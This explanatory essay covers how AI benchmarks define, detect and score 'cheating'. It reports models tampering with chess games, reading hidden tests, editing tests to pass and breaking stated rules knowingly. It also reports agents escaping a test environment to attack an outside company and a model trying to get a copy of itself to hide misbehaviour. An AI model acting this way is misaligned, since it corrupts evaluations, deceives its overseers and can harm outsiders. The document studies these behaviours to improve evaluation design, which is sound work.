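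Intent doesn't affect whether a score is valid. A pass that came from finding the answer online is not evidence of ability, even if the search was innocent. But intent does matter to an operator deciding whether to use the model. The operator can fix a misread instruction by writing a clearer one, but if the model considered the rule and broke it anyway, better instructions may not help, and the operator needs monitoring or a different model. NIST likewise calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction a separate and important issue.

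### Chess, a flight booking and a strategy game

Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems behave, had models play chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat, and told them to win. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that in 88% of its runs OpenAI's o3 altered the game instead of playing it, and that it never won normally. The earlier model o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of its 123 runs. Ward says nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued the objective they had.

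As a test of chess, this is cheating under both definitions. A player who changes the position by anything except a legal move has gone outside the task, even if the instructions said only to win, and the result doesn't measure how well the model plays. Suits would add that the model hadn't won. But the experiment is interesting mainly because it shows what a model does when it can't win fairly, and the tampering is a valid measurement of that. So under CAISI's definition, the same tampering is cheating if the game is a test of chess but not if it is a test of honesty.

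The second case comes from Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the company's policy while handling a flight booking. Its solution was better for the customer than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure.

Opus 4.5 didn't cheat by CAISI's definition, because the gap between what the test should have measured and how it worked lowered the model's score. It probably didn't cheat by AISI's definition either, as long as the policy allowed each step. The company might object that its policy existed to prevent exactly what the model did. In that case, the model helped the customer at the expense of the business it was working for.

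If the grader had checked only whether the customer was satisfied, the same solution would have passed. CAISI would then have to call that pass cheating if the test was meant to show whether the model respects the spirit of a company's policy, even though the model's conduct and reasoning would be the same. This is odd if cheating is something an agent does, but less odd if the aim is only to decide which scores to throw out.

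The third case is the program that beats a professional at a strategy game by controlling forty units at once. This isn't cheating under AISI's definition, because the program stays within the game and gives only legal orders, and no rule limits its speed.

Under CAISI's definition, whether the program cheated depends on why the organisers held the match. If they wanted to know who wins under the game's published rules, the result is valid. If they wanted to compare strategic judgement, the match had a gap, since a player could win by speed, and the program won through that gap. An observer couldn't tell from the replay which case applies, because the replay is identical in both. In the chess case, by contrast, the rules of the game are enough to identify the tampering, as long as the test is about chess.

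### When the harness supplies the answer

In all of these cases, the model is assumed to have found its own way round the task. But the company that enters an agent in a benchmark may have put answers into the harness, in which case the model may only be following its instructions.

Neither official definition fits this case well, because both describe something a model does, and this model hasn't exploited a gap, gone out of scope or broken a rule it was given. The score is still as worthless as if the model had stolen the answers. The company cheated, because it knew the benchmark's rules, wanted an advantage over the other entrants, and stood in the kind of relationship with them that Green requires for cheating. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also apply the word only to submitters.

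Unlike the model's intent, the company's intent matters here. Some harnesses save notes from one attempt and load them into the next. If an agent solves a task and the notes give it the solution on its next attempt, the second score is invalid, though perhaps nobody intended this. The company should withdraw the result and fix the harness. It would be fair to accuse the company of cheating only if it knew about the notes or had avoided checking.

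The transcript can often show whether the harness supplied an answer in the first message or the model found it later by searching. Summaries of results tend to omit this detail. Kouremetis, for instance, mentions an earlier study, Meerkat, which found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs and implicated four models. A reader who sees a model's name next to a cheating rate will naturally blame the model, and may be wrong to do so.

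### Should evaluators keep the word "cheating"?

The word "cheating" is useful because readers know it and it warns them at once that a score shouldn't be trusted. It also suits cases where a model has read a rule, written that it shouldn't break it, and then broken it. A more technical term would make the violation sound like a calibration error.

People who keep the moral word "cheating" often also think that an agent that cuts corners in a test will do so when more is at stake. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) makes this prediction in its headline. There is some evidence for it. Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark broke out of their closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face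 while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. This had consequences for people outside the test, whatever the agents intended.

One objection to the word "cheating" is that it suggests a guilty mind, even with a disclaimer. AISI wrote that it wasn't necessarily implying deceptive intent, but The Next Web still described models that wouldn't admit their guilt. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) similarly calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for headlines but obscures important issues. Talk of "cheating" can obscure a badly built test. If a grader accepts a crashed server as a successful attack, the people who wrote the grader bear some responsibility, but an article about cheating models is unlikely to mention them.

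The usual alternative, "reward hacking", isn't much more neutral. The term comes from training, where a model may learn to get rewards in unintended ways, but a model taking a test usually gets no reward. It is also confusing in security evaluations, where the model is supposed to hack. People don't use it consistently either. Efroni defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, Vaid treats it as another name for cheating, and Gray Swan extends it to an agent that deletes a colleague's file.

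"Unintended solution" is a duller term than "cheating" but more accurate. CAISI's reviewers already use it as a separate flag that they can attach to a score. It doesn't imply a motive, and it covers the bug fix that an agent copied with permission, which would be unfair to call cheating. But it makes an agent that broke into a forbidden system sound merely inventive.

Evaluators could use "cheating" for runs in which the agent broke a rule it had been given, and "unintended solution" for other passes that don't show the intended ability. They would then report two numbers. The first, for readers comparing scores, would be how many passes they threw out for either reason. The second, for companies choosing an agent, would be how often the agent broke a stated rule, including when this gained it nothing.

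## How much does a score change with the treatment of cheating?

How an evaluator treats cheating can change a score by a few percentage points or multiply it by more than twenty. The change depends on how often the model cheated, which tasks it cheated on, and how the evaluator calculates the score from passes and failures.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 60 honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails 25. The score is 60% if the evaluator counts the 15 cheating runs as failures, 75% if it counts them as successes, and about 71% (60 out of 85) if it drops them.

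People who agree about what happened in every run can still report any of these scores, because they assume different things about the 15 tasks. Counting the cheats as failures amounts to assuming that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, counting them as successes that it could have solved them all, and dropping them that it would have solved the same share of them as of the other 85. So if the evaluator caught every cheat, the agent's honest score is between 60% and 75%. That range is about as wide as the one Kouremetis found in real security tests.

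### Why dropping the runs can flatter a model

Dropping the runs changes the test, even though it looks like a fair compromise. If half of the 100 tasks were easy and half were hard, and the agent cheated only on hard ones, the remaining runs would include a larger share of easy tasks.

| Tasks | Passed honestly | Passed by cheating | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 easy | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 hard | 12 | 15 | 23 |

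Dropping the 15 runs in which the agent cheated leaves 50 easy tasks and 35 hard ones. The agent passed 12 of those 35 hard tasks, or 34%, without cheating. If it had done equally well on the 15 it cheated on, it would have passed about five more, for a score of 65%. Dropping the runs raises the score to 71% because it removes tasks that the agent would mostly have failed. Even 65% may be too high, since the agent may have cheated on the hardest ones.

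Dropping the cheated runs can also understate the score. If the agent had cheated only on easy tasks, with the same totals, dropping those runs would still give 71%, but without cheating the agent would probably have passed nearly all of the 15 tasks and scored about 74%. This pattern seems less likely, because an agent has less to gain from a shortcut on a task it can easily solve.

An evaluator can correct for this by estimating the pass rate separately for easy and hard tasks and then giving each group its original weight. This requires some honest runs in every group. If the agent cheated on every attempt at a certain kind of task, the evaluator can't estimate how it would have done without cheating.

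### What a time horizon is

The treatment of cheating matters far more when the evaluator reports a time horizon, the measure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this isn't how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

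To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually pass more of the short tasks than the long ones. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, describes how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. If t is the time a task takes a person, the chance of success is

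p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here h is the horizon, because p is one half when t = h. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success (passes divided by failures) are (h/t)ᵏ.

An invented test shows how sensitive h can be to the treatment of cheating. The model attempts 40 tasks that take a person one hour and 10 that take 16 hours. It passes 36 of the short tasks. Of the 10 long ones, it passes 4 honestly, cheats on 3 and fails 3. With only two lengths of task, the curve goes exactly through both pass rates, so h can be calculated directly from them.

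If the cheats count as failures, the odds of success are 36/4 = 9 on the short tasks and 4/6 on the long ones. Dividing the first by the second gives 16ᵏ = 13.5, so k is about 0.94. Since hᵏ = 9, the horizon is about 10 hours. The other treatments change only the odds on the long tasks.

| Treatment of the 3 cheats | Long tasks passed | All tasks passed | k | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
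| Failures | 4 of 10 | 80% | 0.94 | 10 hours |
| Dropped | 4 of 7 | 85% | 0.69 | 24 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 | 86% | 0.49 | 91 hours |

Three runs out of 50 move the pass rate by six percentage points but make the horizon nine times as long. One reason is that all three are on long tasks, where few other runs constrain the curve. Passing more long tasks flattens the curve, so it falls to 50% at a much longer task length. The scale is also logarithmic, so each equal step in the crossing point multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

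The 91 hours is also nearly six times the length of the longest task, so the figure depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape beyond that point. If the model had passed two more of the long tasks, its pass rate would have been 90% at both lengths, and the test would have given a flat curve with no horizon.

METR's real tasks come in many lengths, so its curve runs near the results instead of exactly through them. But the same thing can happen to any model that passes most of the tasks except the longest.

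### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. This definition covers both exploiting flawed tests, which concerns CAISI, and breaking rules, which concerns AISI, but only when doing so improves the model's result.

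METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In some runs the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and in another task it obtained hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
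| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | No interval reported |

A person working full-time would need nearly seven weeks to work 270 hours and more than five years to work 11,400. Transformer notes that, by the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

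METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range in which METR thinks its tasks give reliable results. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the upper end of that interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

The 11.3-hour figure is the easiest to defend, because it follows METR's usual method and has the narrowest interval. It is a cautious lower estimate only if METR found all the cheating. The honest horizon would be shorter if some of the passes METR accepted were also cheats, and longer if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different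 horizon for the same model.

Even this interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is wide, with the top eight times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. The newer model's interval is probably wider partly because few tasks are long enough to challenge it. Fixing that would take more long tasks rather than better detection of cheating.

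METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and did not believe it could fully automate AI research. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

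METR would not be entirely reassured if it detected fewer cheats in a later model. The model might be more honest, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model did avoid detection, all three treatments would give nearly the same horizon, and they would all be too high.

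### The same model at 70% and 100%

A score can also change a great deal when nobody cheats. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model achieved this with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% with the standard one. The benchmark's rules allowed both setups.

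The choice of harness changes which model comes first. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. Claude Fable 5.2's higher score presumably comes from an adapted harness too, since it is well above the standard score Faisal gives.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
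| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so much worse when the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. On the benchmark's public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

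A person playing the games can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so an adapted harness gives a model something the human players had. But ARC Prize did not give its human players a scratch pad, and even the standard harness lets a model keep written notes, so neither harness reproduces the human conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but it thinks a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

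The amount of reasoning a model does can also affect its score. In ARC Prize's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, but at least 96.7% at every setting in the adapted harness. In the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Chance may have played a part, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

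These differences make it easy to exaggerate progress. In ARC Prize's table of results, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% with the standard harness, and GPT-6, released less than two months later, scored 99.95% with the adapted one. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly criticized how OpenAI used the 99.9% score when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

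### Does ARC-AGI-3 reward efficient execution?

ARC-AGI-3 rewards models for needing few actions, but not for performing them quickly or precisely. A StarCraft program's perfect execution would not help here, because the games are turn-based, players can take as long as they like over each move, and no move requires precise control.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation. For each level of a game, the baseline is the number of actions used by a middling human among those who played the game for the first time. The model's score on a level it completes is

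(human actions / model's actions)².

A model that uses 20 actions where the human used 10 scores 25%, and one that uses 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more in a game's score. If a model completes only the first four levels of a five-level game, it can't score above (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played. The final score is the average over all the games.

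A model can score at most 115% on a level. The square root of 1.15 is about 1.07, so a model reaches this limit when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. With an adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, so most of its lead had no effect on its score. The extra 15% can make up for a level where the model used more actions than the human, so an overall score of 100% doesn't mean that the model was at least as efficient as the human on every level.

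The score counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use. This suits the purpose of the test, which is to measure how much experience of a new game a player needs before mastering it. But it also favours players who can think at length with little effort. A model can use thousands of dollars of computation to choose its moves without lowering its score. For a person, clicking on something to see what happens is often easier than working it out. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but no reason to use fewer actions.

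The advantage is larger when the model can write programs. In a separate experiment that allowed this, GPT-6 Astra built working models of the games and used them to search for solutions. Moves it tried in these programs didn't count as actions, while a person trying the same moves in the game would have used up an action each time. ARC Prize, whose official tests don't provide tools by default, says these results show what the model and its tools can do together.

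A score of 100% is also a higher standard than matching the average person. The baseline for a level excludes people who never completed it, but their failures still lower the average human score. OpenAI estimated from play records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable either, because ARC Prize changed the scoring rules after previewing the benchmark. The old rule used the second-best human on each level as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. Suppose the second-best player completed a level in 10 actions and the median player, the new baseline, took 16. The same 20-action run by a model would score 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one.

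### Tao on the conditions of a contest

In 2025, after several AI systems had attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance a system gets and how people report its results. Whether current AI can do a task therefore has no simple yes-or-no answer, in his view.

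Tao thought that results on Olympiad problems could not be compared unless the contestants had the same time, tools and number of attempts. At the Olympiad, each country sends six high-school students and a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. The students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems a day, using only pen and paper. They can't talk to one another or to the leader. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect solutions. The contest would be much easier, even with the same problems, if the students had several days or a computer, or could compare answers.

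The number of attempts is the easiest of these to overlook. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, as if several students had worked separately and then chosen one answer to hand in. If each of six students working independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. A team that can recognise the correct solution will therefore look far stronger than any of its members.

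OpenAI said that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. The students had the same time and tools, but a computer can make many attempts at once in that time. AI systems have since gone well beyond Olympiad problems, but they are still hard to compare with people or with one another.

None of this is cheating if the developer states the conditions. A team that openly submits the best of 100 solutions is in a different kind of contest from a student working with a pen, and the dispute starts when someone puts both results in the same table.

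### What to ask before comparing two scores

Before deciding that one system is better than another because its score is higher, a reader should ask:

- Did both take the same version of the test, with the same scoring rule?
- What could each system remember, and which tools could it use?
- How many attempts did it make, and who or what chose the one that counted?
- How much time and money could it spend? ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, for example, but every run it published for GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000.
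- How did the evaluator look for cheating, and what happened to the score when it found some?
- How large is the margin of error?

Readers often can't find out everything about a score, but they may still be able to tell which agent did better. Suppose a second agent takes the invented test of 100 tasks and never cheats. If it passes 80, it beats the first agent under every treatment of cheating, since even the most generous gives the first agent 75%. If it passes 55, it loses under every treatment. If it passes 65, it wins when cheating counts as failure and loses otherwise, so the reader has to decide which treatment is right. To make this comparison, the reader needs only each agent's number of honest passes, cheats and failures, which an evaluator can publish in one line.

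## How should a benchmark state the rules it expects a system to respect?

A benchmark should name the ability it measures, list every rule its evaluators will enforce and no others, and state in advance how breaking a rule affects a system's score. If the designers leave any of this open, people will argue about it after the results are in, as the two engineers did over the copied bug fix. Organisers of a match between a person and a program face much the same decisions. It helps to make them in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

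### Naming the ability

The draft guide that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) starts with how to define a test's objective, then covers running the test and reporting its results. "Bug-fixing ability" is too vague an objective because it could mean the ability to work out a fix, or the ability to get a bug fixed by any means a programmer might use, including copying a published fix.

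The instructions also need to state the benchmark's aim. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which agents could reach a chess engine while they played. The original instructions said the evaluators wanted to measure agents' ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of runs. When Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, so that the aim was to measure chess ability "with other players", the rate fell to 15%. For Claude Fable 5.1, it fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but Astra's drop is far too large to be chance. Neither version of the sentence mentioned engines, but an agent that has to beat an unbeatable opponent could reasonably conclude that the evaluators expect it to use whatever it finds.

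Designers then have to decide which of the machine's advantages count as part of the ability being tested. People generally don't mind that a coding agent types faster than a person, but speed could spoil a match meant to compare strategies. Time limits also affect how much speed counts. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives agents eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time, so speed hardly affects their scores.

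Earlier versions of Terminal-Bench had tighter time limits, and one entrant, OB-1, ran with longer ones. Its developer said it hadn't known that changing them was cheating. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) clarified that every entrant must work under the same limits. OB-1 ran again with the correct limits and returned to first place. It took the second run to show that the extra time hadn't decided its rank.

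### Tools, information and the internet

Benchmark developers must next decide which tools and information to allow, and the hardest case is the internet. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI, the agency's AI centre, had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this from the others' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setup. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers publish such conditions with the tasks.

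Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up answers, but it also makes the test less like real work. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. On security tasks they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factorised numbers. Without these aids, a model may score below its real ability. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline, and to let agents in its security tests install packages and visit sites on an approved list.

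Terminal-Bench 3.0 took the opposite approach to coding tasks. It leaves the internet open, because its maintainers believe agents show their capabilities best with all their tools, and tells agents not to look for solutions or hints to the particular task. The maintainers call this instruction "surprisingly effective" but give no figure. An open internet also requires ongoing maintenance, since the next version had to drop two tasks because their solutions were public.

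Whether to allow web access depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform in a job where it has a browser should test it with one. If the company wants to know whether the agent can solve problems nobody has solved before, it should probably test the agent offline.

### Turning a vague rule into a precise one

CAISI advises evaluators to put into the instructions "all and only" the rules they intend to enforce. If a rule is missing, systems will interpret the task differently, and the scores will partly measure how they interpreted it. A rule that is too broad forbids sensible work, so a system that obeys it will look less capable than one that doesn't.

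CAISI had made both mistakes in its instructions for CVE-Bench, the benchmark on which some models crashed the server instead of exploiting the given vulnerability. The old rule limited agents to the files and machines CAISI had provided, and said they would fail "the interview" if they looked up exploits or further details of the vulnerability. Taken literally, it forbade downloading the target software's source code, a common practice among human security researchers that CAISI considered reasonable. But no rule required agents to use the given vulnerability, so crashing the server some other way wasn't forbidden.

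| What the agent does | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads the target's source code | Forbidden, though CAISI had no objection to it | Allowed |
| Looks up exploit code or a detailed analysis of the vulnerability | Forbidden | Forbidden, with any tool |
| Causes the outcome without using the vulnerability | Not mentioned | The task ends and the attempt counts as a failure |

CAISI also put the rules in clearly labelled blocks and stopped using those blocks for hints. The new wording helped the agents. It also reduced false alarms from the models that CAISI uses to check transcripts, presumably because the instructions now stated explicitly what CAISI objected to.

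The new rules still leave some doubtful cases. For example, it may be unclear whether the software's own release notes count as additional information about the vulnerability. But that is a much smaller uncertainty than whether the model may look at the source code at all.

### Do systems obey stated rules?

Models obey stated rules more often than unstated ones, but some break them anyway. Kouremetis's study for Dreadnode is the broadest test on security tasks. It ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, once for each combination, for a total of 1,518 runs. One set didn't mention cheating, the standard set prohibited it, and the severe set also threatened automatic failure. Kouremetis left out 23 runs because one model had mostly stopped without attempting anything.

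| Instructions | Attempted to cheat | Passed | Passed without cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Under the severe instructions, honest passes rose by about eight points, but the overall pass rate fell by about five, which on its own would make the models look worse. Some models that had gone straight for a shortcut could evidently solve the task honestly. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without any instruction, 11 of them by cheating. Under the standard instructions, it passed 20, none by cheating.

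Kouremetis's shorter summary of the study reports that four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but the full paper treats such increases as noise. Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions. Even where no cheating occurred, the result on a task changed between sets of instructions 18.9% of the time, so a difference of four tasks or fewer for one model means little. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from 7 tasks to 16 under the standard instructions, but attempted no cheating under the severe ones.

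Between the first set of instructions and the severe one, the number of runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25. More worryingly, the number in which a model probed the test's own systems for the answer rose from 15 to 20. The severe instructions explicitly prohibited both. In seven runs, a model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and did it anyway.

The exact wording of a rule can matter as much as whether the rule exists. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. If the specification implies that a function should return 2, the altered test might demand 3. The researchers told models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. The harder tasks were real bugs from SWE-bench, and the others were short, self-contained problems. With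 a single expected answer changed in each task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the harder tasks and 2.9% of the short ones, where the ideal score is zero.

Zhong and colleagues then compared four wordings on short problems whose tests contradicted each other. All four forbade changing the tests. The strictest added an instruction to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and told the model not to shape its code to fit such a test. GPT-5 cheated as much as 92% of the time under the looser wordings, but only 1% under the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Similar strict wording was much less effective on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time. Letting models end the attempt by asking for a human reduced that to 9%, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

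Phan and colleagues object that an agent given a contradictory test may repair what it takes to be a mistake and openly say that it did so. This is a fair objection to calling every pass on such a test cheating. It also supports giving agents a permitted way to report a broken test, because they then have no need to repair it.

Models newer than those in *ImpossibleBench* are also sensitive to wording. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to tasks in ten categories where the instructions otherwise mostly left honesty implicit. GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell less, from 74.9% to 58.9%. In one category, the original instructions already forbade computing with code, but Astra cheated in every run without the reminder and in 5% of runs with it. In some of those runs, Astra may have cheated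 by reading a stored answer, which the instructions didn't mention.

A reminder can also have very little effect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a pattern that raised the public test score but was useless on new data. Adding a rule against relying on such patterns reduced cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the agents usually showed that they had noticed the shortcut. Perhaps they didn't regard using it as cheating, since a modeller's job is to find patterns in data. Wording that works on one model or task may not work on another, so designers have to test it.

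### Checking the rules and scoring violations

When designers can make a violation impossible with few drawbacks, they should do that instead of relying on a rule. NIST suggests keeping agents from editing the files used in scoring, adding tests that agents don't know about, and removing leftover files that reveal the answer. But these measures have drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests entirely, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests without changing them restored their performance on those tasks but left other ways to cheat.

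Reviewers have to catch the rest from transcripts, since AISI found that asking agents whether they cheated is unreliable. CAISI tells three reviewer models the intended solution and combines their scores. Kouremetis found that a single judge model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. He added a program that searched for suspicious commands. When the program and the judge disagreed, he asked the judge to reconsider, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

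Designers should also choose how to score violations before they see any results, because the choice can change which system wins. NIST suggests that evaluators can find and discard the affected runs when violations are rare, but should fail those runs automatically when violations are common. Discarding runs can inflate the score of a system that cheats on the hard tasks, so failing them is the safer default.

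Terminal-Bench penalises models and the people who submit them differently. If the model exploits a loophole, that attempt scores zero. If the submitters cheat, for instance by supplying answers, the maintainers take down the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may return. They announced these penalties after several incidents, including one in which they removed OB-1 from the leaderboard because its developer had stored solutions inside the agent.

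A score of zero doesn't discourage cheating on a task the agent would fail anyway. Suppose reviewers catch a cheat with probability q. An honest failure scores 0, while cheating scores 1 − q on average. A penalty P for each cheat they catch would remove the gain if

P > (1 − q)/q.

In tests by Zhong and colleagues, monitoring models caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. For cheating to lower a system's expected score, the penalty would have to exceed about half a task's credit at the 65% detection rate, and nearly one and a half tasks' credit at 42%. But a score with penalties mixes ability with conduct. It is clearer to give a cheating attempt zero and publish the number of violations next to the score, where customers can see it.

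Finally, a benchmark's makers should publish how the conditions for people differed from those for the machine. The conditions don't need to be identical, since people have to sleep, but if the makers say that an agent beats professional programmers, readers need to know how long the programmers had, whether they knew the software, what they earned for finishing, and whether they could search the web or use an AI assistant.

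### Rules for a strategy match

Here is a short set of rules for a match between a professional and a program at a game like StarCraft II. The numbers are examples, and organisers would take the real ones from recordings of professionals during combat in the game.

1. The match tests strategy: what to build, where to fight, and when to attack or retreat.
2. The program sees one screen of the map at a time, plus the same small overview map as the human. It may move its view at most twice a second.
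3. Everything it sees reaches it 250 milliseconds late.
4. It may give at most 6 commands in any one second and 25 in any five seconds. Each selection, order and target counts as a command, and so do repeats.
5. The match software adds an aiming error to each click, as large as a professional's at the same speed.
6. Neither side may receive advice or outside data during a game. A week before the match, each side gets recordings of the other's last ten games.
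7. The human plays their usual race with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, may not use a key that gives several commands at once, and has ten practice games against the program.
8. The match software enforces rules 2 to 5, and a neutral referee keeps its logs. If a fault lets the program exceed a limit, the two sides replay the game. If its team exceeds a limit deliberately, the team forfeits the match.
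9. The two sides play eleven games. The organisers will announce a better strategist only if one side wins at least nine.
10. No other limits apply.

The one-second limit in rule 4 prevents the program from saving up commands for a burst, which AlphaStar's five-second cap allowed. The rule also specifies what counts as a command. The terms for Grok's proposed League of Legends match are vaguer. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that Grok would be limited to average human capabilities, which could mean those of the average professional or the average player.

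If the match software enforces the limits, nobody has to judge afterwards whether the program was too fast. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a similar arrangement for matches between AI models, where openly published harnesses enforce the rules of the game. The final rankings there are based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. No professional will play that many, so rule 9 requires a lopsided result. Two equal players would produce a score at least as lopsided as nine wins to two only about 7% of the time.

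Under Rule 10, the professional has no grounds for complaint if the program wins with a strange strategy or because it never gets discouraged.

The organisers might instead want to know who is better at StarCraft as a whole, including execution. They would then name unit control as part of the test in rule 1 and drop rules 3, 4 and 5, which take away that skill. Rule 2 would keep the single screen, because deciding where to look is part of the game, but drop the limit on moving the view, because moving it quickly is part of execution. A new rule would require the program to work from the screen image and move a pointer, as the human does, rather than pick units from a list. A program that won by controlling forty units at once would then have won fairly, but its makers couldn't present the win as evidence of better strategy.

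### Rules for a coding benchmark

A benchmark needs instructions for the agent and a published description for everyone else. Suppose it measures whether an agent can work out a fix for an unfamiliar bug. The agent would read these rules:

1. Fix the bug described in the report. Your fix must work in every case the report covers, including cases that the visible tests leave out.
2. You may run any installed program, and read or change any file in the project except the tests, which you may only read.
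3. You have eight hours and no internet connection. The packages you need are already there.
4. If a test contradicts the report, stop and explain the contradiction. If you are right, this counts as a pass.
5. An attempt that breaks rule 1 or 2 scores zero, even if it passes the tests.

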